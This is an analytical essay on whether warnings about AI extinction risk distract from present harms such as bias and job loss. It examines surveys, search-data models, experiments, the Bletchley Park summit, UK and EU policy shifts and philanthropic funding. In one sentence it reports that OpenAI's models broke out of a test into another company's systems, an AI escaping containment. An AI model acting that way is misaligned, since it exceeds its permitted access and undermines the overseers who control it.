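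Limited money can also be a reason to cooperate. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) recommends a joined-up approach because separate camps of specialists may use resources inefficiently, and notes that Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher had made similar points. Price also quotes Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's observation that current decisions about a technology can heavily constrain later ones. A government that sets up a competent AI regulator to deal with discrimination will already have one if a more serious danger emerges.

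Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions whether the two concerns are separate. Most writing on the subject assumes what Kasirzadeh calls a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster. In the alternative, an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions build up and reinforce each other, and society gradually loses its ability to recover, until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse it can't reverse.

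Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have ruined public debate, surveillance has destroyed trust, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and badly secured household devices have given attackers a way in. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust each other drift into war. Nearly every element of the scenario is a more severe form of a present harm that the critics list. If this is a realistic route to catastrophe, work on those harms also addresses existential risk.

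The first difficulty is that Kasirzadeh uses the broad meaning of existential risk, whereas Swoboda and co-authors mean only extinction. Civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilisation. That makes a global collapse more plausible, but it doesn't show that humanity would die out. The second, practical difficulty is that governments would have to pay for two systems. Kasirzadeh proposes central control for decisive risks, similar to the system for limiting nuclear weapons, and a network of bodies watching different sectors for accumulative risks.

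Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, apply the accumulative idea to jobs. They cite a study in which online job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% after the release of ChatGPT, and they argue that declining shared prosperity and impaired learning could eventually destabilise society. They also suggest that people have some control over society because they take part in the economy, so those who lose their place in the economy lose some of that control. This would connect job loss to the fear of losing control to machines.

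Hazra and colleagues call their position balanced because they want work on jobs in addition to work on catastrophe. In support, they cite the Swoboda preprint for the point that human judgements about long-term catastrophe can be biased and poorly founded, though Swoboda and co-authors use a similar point to suggest that more drastic precautions may be necessary. But Hazra and colleagues also complain that AI safety research has a "narrow focus" on misuse and existential risk and overlooks workers. So even people who see the two concerns as connected can feel that one of them gets too little attention.

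### How large are the risks?

Even if everyone agreed on how much attention present harms had lost, whether that was a mistake would depend on how large the risks are. If astronomers found a comet with a one in ten chance of hitting the Earth in twenty years, few people would call planning for it a distraction from road repairs, though it might well take money from them. If the warning came from an astrologer, it would not justify even an hour of parliamentary time. Most of the quarrel about distraction is about which of these cases AI resembles, and it would be more useful to argue about that directly.

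Price's rule for people who are unsure is that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In its simplest form, this means multiplying the probability by the loss, so a loss a thousand times greater deserves the same concern at a thousandth of the probability.

Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. For a technology that might kill eight billion people, Price suggests a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk based on commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. The comparison is loose, since the risk per flight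 is not the same as the risk of developing a technology. Still, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be ten times higher than this limit.

Price concludes that people who want to set extinction risk aside should bear a heavier burden of proof than people who want to look into it, just as criminal courts demand more of the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. The obvious objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can demand attention for anything by inventing a big enough disaster. Price answers that decision-makers have to rely on experts to filter such claims, and that many leading scientists are worried about AI and give probabilities that are far from tiny.

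Some people who worry about extinction suspect that the complaint is really about status. If governments act on extinction warnings, the people who gave them look right and critics such as Timnit Gebru look wrong. People might then listen less to the critics about everything else they care about. This would explain why hardly anyone says that hospital infections distract from surgical errors, since much the same people campaign about both. The suspicion may be partly right, but it is a guess about motives and doesn't show that the critics are mistaken. Someone can also call a topic a distraction because they think the danger isn't real, as a doctor would if patients kept asking about curses.

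A critic who thinks the risk is negligible has better answers than that. Price's rule requires a probability, and the critic can deny that anyone has a meaningful one. Müller and Spielkamp point out that surveys of AI scientists collect personal judgements about something that has never happened, unlike the frequencies observed in repeated coin tosses. The estimates also vary. Among the papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed, one suggests that language-based AI agents could bring the chance of catastrophe down to about 0.05%, and another argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Price would reply that rough probabilities are normal in risk management and that ignoring a risk is also a decision. Both are true, but neither point establishes which estimate to use.

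The critic can also accept Price's low bar for taking a danger seriously and still object to the amount of attention, since a few well-funded research groups might meet that bar without front-page coverage. Or the critic can argue that nothing useful can be done yet, as the computer scientist Andrew Ng did in 2015 when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. That argument is much less convincing now that OpenAI's models have broken out of a test and into another company's systems, though a break-in is still far from extinction.

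## What the evidence shows about attention, money and policy

Swoboda and colleagues take most of their evidence about attention from a December 2023 blog post by Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance. After noticing that people confidently asserted or denied the distraction claim without checking it, Grunewald looked at policies, Google searches, social media followers, grants and the history of environmentalism. Grunewald considers each kind of evidence weak alone, but says that together they give "some reason to think" that attention to extinction risk had not yet reduced attention or money for present harms. Grunewald discloses being closer to the people who worry about extinction than to those who work on present harms.

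### Searches, followers and grants

The most careful part of Grunewald's post is a statistical model of Google searches from January 2022 onwards. People were searching more for everything to do with AI, so Grunewald assumes that general interest in AI drives interest in both extinction and present harms, and estimates what interest in extinction adds after allowing for that. The estimate depends on whether people searched more or less for a topic such as algorithmic bias when searches about extinction were unusually high for the level of interest in AI at the time.

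Grunewald measures the effects in standard deviations. An effect of 0.3 means that when searches about extinction rise by one standard deviation, searches for the other topic rise by 0.3 of one, which is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 62nd. These are some of the fourteen results:

| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in extinction | 95% interval | Actual change after extinction became news |
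|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| Joy Buolamwini | −0.1 | −0.24 to 0.13 | +0.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |

For ten of the fourteen topics the interval includes zero, so the model doesn't show whether interest in extinction raised or lowered interest in them. Of the other four, the two positive effects are for a prominent critic and an organisation of critics, and the two negative effects are for subjects. This may be because journalists writing about extinction quoted someone who disagreed, and readers looked that person up without becoming more interested in the harms. But the estimate for algorithmic bias leans the other way, and Grunewald calls copyright fairly uninformative because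 it covers so much besides AI.

Searches for copyright and AI ethics rose a lot, but according to the model they would have risen more without the interest in extinction, as in the invented example in the previous section. Swoboda and colleagues cite Grunewald for the claim that interest in AI ethics "has grown or remained steady". That claim relies on the kind of number in the last column of the table, whereas the estimated effect of interest in extinction on searches for AI ethics is slightly negative.

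None of these estimates deserves much confidence. The model is right only if nothing else affects both sets of searches, and Grunewald admits that something probably does. For example, a televised hearing about bias and extinction would increase searches for both and make it look as if interest in one had raised interest in the other. The model could also miss a real benefit. If the extinction warnings made people more interested in AI generally, and some then read about bias, the model would attribute that benefit to general interest in AI.

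Grunewald tested the model on people who warn about extinction, since interest in the subject should increase searches for them. The model estimated increases of 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations for Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but a decrease of 0.1 for the safety researcher Paul Christiano. If the model can be wrong by about that much, the estimated decrease of 0.1 for AI ethics may not reflect a real decrease.

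People who work on present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the spring of 2023 as before, so they weren't losing their audience. Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and Emily Bender each had a sudden jump in followers around that time. These data don't separate the effect of the extinction debate from that of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in the same few weeks.

Grunewald lists grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations to three organisations that work on present harms (the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People and the Distributed AI Research Institute). Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. Swoboda and colleagues accurately describe this as continued funding. But the listed grants total about $3.1 million in 2021 and $3.3 million in 2023, which is roughly flat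 before inflation. Foundations also take months to decide, so grants made in 2023 are unlikely to reflect a change of mood that began that spring. Grunewald acknowledges this, and claims only that the worst and most immediate outcomes now look implausible.

All these data stop in 2023, more than a year before the preprint came out and nearly two years before the journal article did. The paper's main evidence on attention therefore covers only the first months of the period the paper discusses.

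### What warnings do to readers

An experiment can avoid the problem of hidden causes because the researchers decide who sees the warnings. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

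Participants read five headlines with short introductions about extinction, present harms or the benefits of AI, except for a control group, which read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would be the same across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

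The warnings worked, in the sense that people who read them rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale the increase was 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The question for the Distraction Argument is what the same warnings did to ratings of present harms:

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
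| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this far from zero if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they tested dozens of hypotheses, and testing that many will produce some low values by chance. Six of the seven estimated effects on present harms are positive, and the only one that is significant after the adjustment is an increase. The critics would predict the reverse, although the later studies didn't clearly confirm the increase.

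The exception is the rating of impact in the second study. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but the evidence is about as strong as it would be just below it. This result looks like distraction, or at least like a contrast effect, where a biased hiring tool seems minor next to the end of humanity. In the third study, however, the effect disappeared and the estimate was slightly positive. Participants in the second study rated one randomly chosen statement about present harms, while those in the third rated all of them. The third study's sample was also entirely American. Still, it was the larger study, and Hoes and Gilardi designed it partly to check the earlier results, so the drop in the second was probably due to chance or a fragile effect.

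The article's title goes further than this. A non-significant result is compatible with no effect, but it may also be compatible with a real one. The estimate and unadjusted p-value for impact in the third study imply a 95% interval from a fall of nearly 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which includes a small distraction effect. To show that any distraction is too small to matter, researchers would have to set a threshold beforehand and then show that every effect in the interval is smaller than that. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi say more cautiously that they "do not find consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is also careful, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

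A bigger limitation is that participants rated each danger separately, so they could raise one rating without lowering another. Newspapers and committees have limited space and time, so they have to choose which dangers to address. Experiments of this kind show participants headlines that have already been chosen, so they cannot detect whether talk of extinction leads editors to commission fewer stories about present harms. A few minutes of reading on a survey website is also weak evidence of how a legislator responds to a year of lobbying or how a foundation decides what to fund.

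In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three messages for each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Fifteen times, each person saw four random messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second to last among most demographic groups.

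Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction is a real danger and want the public to demand regulation, so they had no obvious reason to hope for this result. But they already believed that talk of extinction puts people off, and three messages are a small sample of what could be said about it. A single message can drag down a theme's average, as one line about a chatbot therapist did for mental health.

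Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people, when asked directly, say they are concerned about losing control of AI. That is close to the 57% who were concerned about jobs in a five-country survey from June 2025. But people rank extinction lower when they have to weigh it against other concerns. This counts against the critics' view that a dramatic subject will push out the others, at least among the general public.

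The evidence is also a problem for Swoboda and colleagues, who argue that warnings of extinction strengthen the case for regulating AI now. Trippenbach and colleagues find little sign that the warnings made the public more interested in regulation. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit. They rose in late August 2025, when the press was covering a present harm, suicides linked to chatbots.

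### The summit at Bletchley Park

The critics' best institutional example is the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, five months after the extinction statement. In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants, the organisers chose to focus on two kinds of risk: misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. They said this was "not to minimise" misinformation, bias and mass automation, which they thought other international processes and national governments could handle better.

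The programme followed that choice. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the first day's roundtables. Of the four about risks, three dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and the fourth dealt with harms to society. Participants in the fourth described the threat to democracy, civil rights and equality as "existential", perhaps because the word was drawing attention that autumn.

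Swoboda and colleagues defend the summit's focus as normal for an international meeting. They say climate summits put global warming ahead of habitat loss and air pollution. The comparison comes from Grunewald, who argues that countries can deal with local problems at home but need to work together on global ones. Grunewald also concedes, in a point Swoboda and colleagues leave out, that the summit is "some evidence that x-risk is crowding out other concerns", though weaker than the evidence against this from Biden's executive order.

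The comparison only partly works. A few companies sell the same models worldwide, so a biased or deceptive model is also an international problem. The British government accepted this when it pointed to work on such harms at the OECD, the Council of Europe and elsewhere. Its better argument was that a new summit shouldn't duplicate the work those bodies were already doing.

Talk of extinction very probably influenced the UK government's plans for the summit, since it would hardly have held a roundtable on loss of control if nobody had been warning about it. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the summit with bringing long-term risks to the front of the discussion about AI safety. Some critics thought the harm extended beyond the summit's agenda. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the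 Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who had objected that the meaning of "frontier model" keeps changing and that the term leaves existing models out of regulation and attention.

Without the 2023 warnings about extinction risk, the British government would probably not have invited a hundred people to Bletchley Park to discuss bias instead. It might well have held no summit at all, in which case the warnings led to a roundtable on present harms that would not otherwise have happened. The summit could still have taken resources away from work on present harms, for example the time officials and ministers spent preparing for it over several months, but nobody seems to have measured that.

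### From safety to security

The British government announced an AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit. On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

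Critics were alarmed when a government body publicly ruled out work on bias, one of the main present harms. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports the reaction of Michael Birtwistle, also of the Ada Lovelace Institute, and a wider worry that the government was turning from safety to national security. The AI Now Institute, an American group that is usually critical of the industry, also read the change as a turn towards defence and national security. The strongest critics therefore blamed the change on security priorities, not on fear of extinction.

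The government gave security and growth as its reasons for dropping the word "safety". Kyle said the change would help Britain "unleash AI and grow the economy", and Fortune (2025) noted how similar this sounded to the new American position against being risk-averse about AI. If the government had mainly feared extinction, it would have had no reason to drop the word.

Fear of extinction may still have helped to create the division between bias and "serious" risks that security officials later found useful. The practice of leaving bias to others while a specialist body handles "serious" risks goes back to the summit, where loss of control was one of the two risks treated as serious. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) also wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that the country could not safely ignore them.

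It is unclear how much bias work the institute gave up. Kyle said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. Kyle's letter assigned bias to other programmes in his department, including a Fairness Innovation Challenge. Fraud and AI-generated images of child abuse are also present harms, and the renamed institute got a new team to work on criminal misuse, so the change was partly a shift from one set of present harms to another.

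### Europe's postponed rules

The most serious recent setback for regulating present harms came when the European Union delayed part of its AI Act. The Act imposes requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software that employers use to select job applicants. These requirements deal with bias, inaccuracy and lack of transparency, much the same problems that the critics raise. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

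The law gives practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards that companies need to comply with the rules were late, as were the national authorities meant to enforce them, and going ahead anyway would have raised costs. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) cites legal uncertainty as the reason and reports a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. In EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna welcomed "another decisive step towards a more competitive European Union". The statement traces the policy to reports by Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta on the European economy.

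People who doubt the official reasons don't suspect a hidden fear of extinction. In the legal commentary *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding and complains that the changes are cosmetic and only buy time. If concern about extinction had disappeared in 2023, the standards would still have been late and European companies would still have complained about costs.

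The same law also adds protections against present harms. It bans AI tools for making sexual images of real people without their consent, and it lets more companies and public bodies process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. Those additions don't make up for sixteen months or more without the high-risk rules. Critics trying to explain the delay would learn more from studying industry lobbying and the standards bodies than warnings about superintelligence.

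### Where the money goes

Philanthropy for AI safety has grown sharply since Grunewald wrote. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It was on course to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone.

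The nearest figure for work on present harms dates from November 2023, when ten American foundations promised more than $200 million over an unspecified number of years, as Grunewald reports. A single funder of AI safety committed more than that in one month. Some safety and security work also makes today's systems more reliable, but the gap is too large for this overlap to explain.

The critics are right that the funding gap is wide, but it shows only which cause has richer supporters. It would show distraction only if some of the money would otherwise have gone to present harms. Coefficient Giving picks causes by how important and neglected it thinks they are, and over the same period it raised its biosecurity spending from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in 2026. If it stopped funding AI safety, the money would be more likely to go to biosecurity or some other cause than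 to the Algorithmic Justice League. Better evidence of distraction would be a foundation like Ford or MacArthur cutting its grants for work on present harms to fund work on extinction risk, and the grants that Grunewald lists show no such cuts up to 2023.

Money can also influence what researchers study. Part of Coefficient Giving's billion goes to recruiting and training researchers, and a computer science graduate who takes a well-paid fellowship in AI safety can't spend the same years studying discrimination in hiring software. Some of those graduates would otherwise have worked for an AI company or a bank, and others might have joined the critics. A survey asking applicants what they would have done without the fellowship could give a rough idea of how many.
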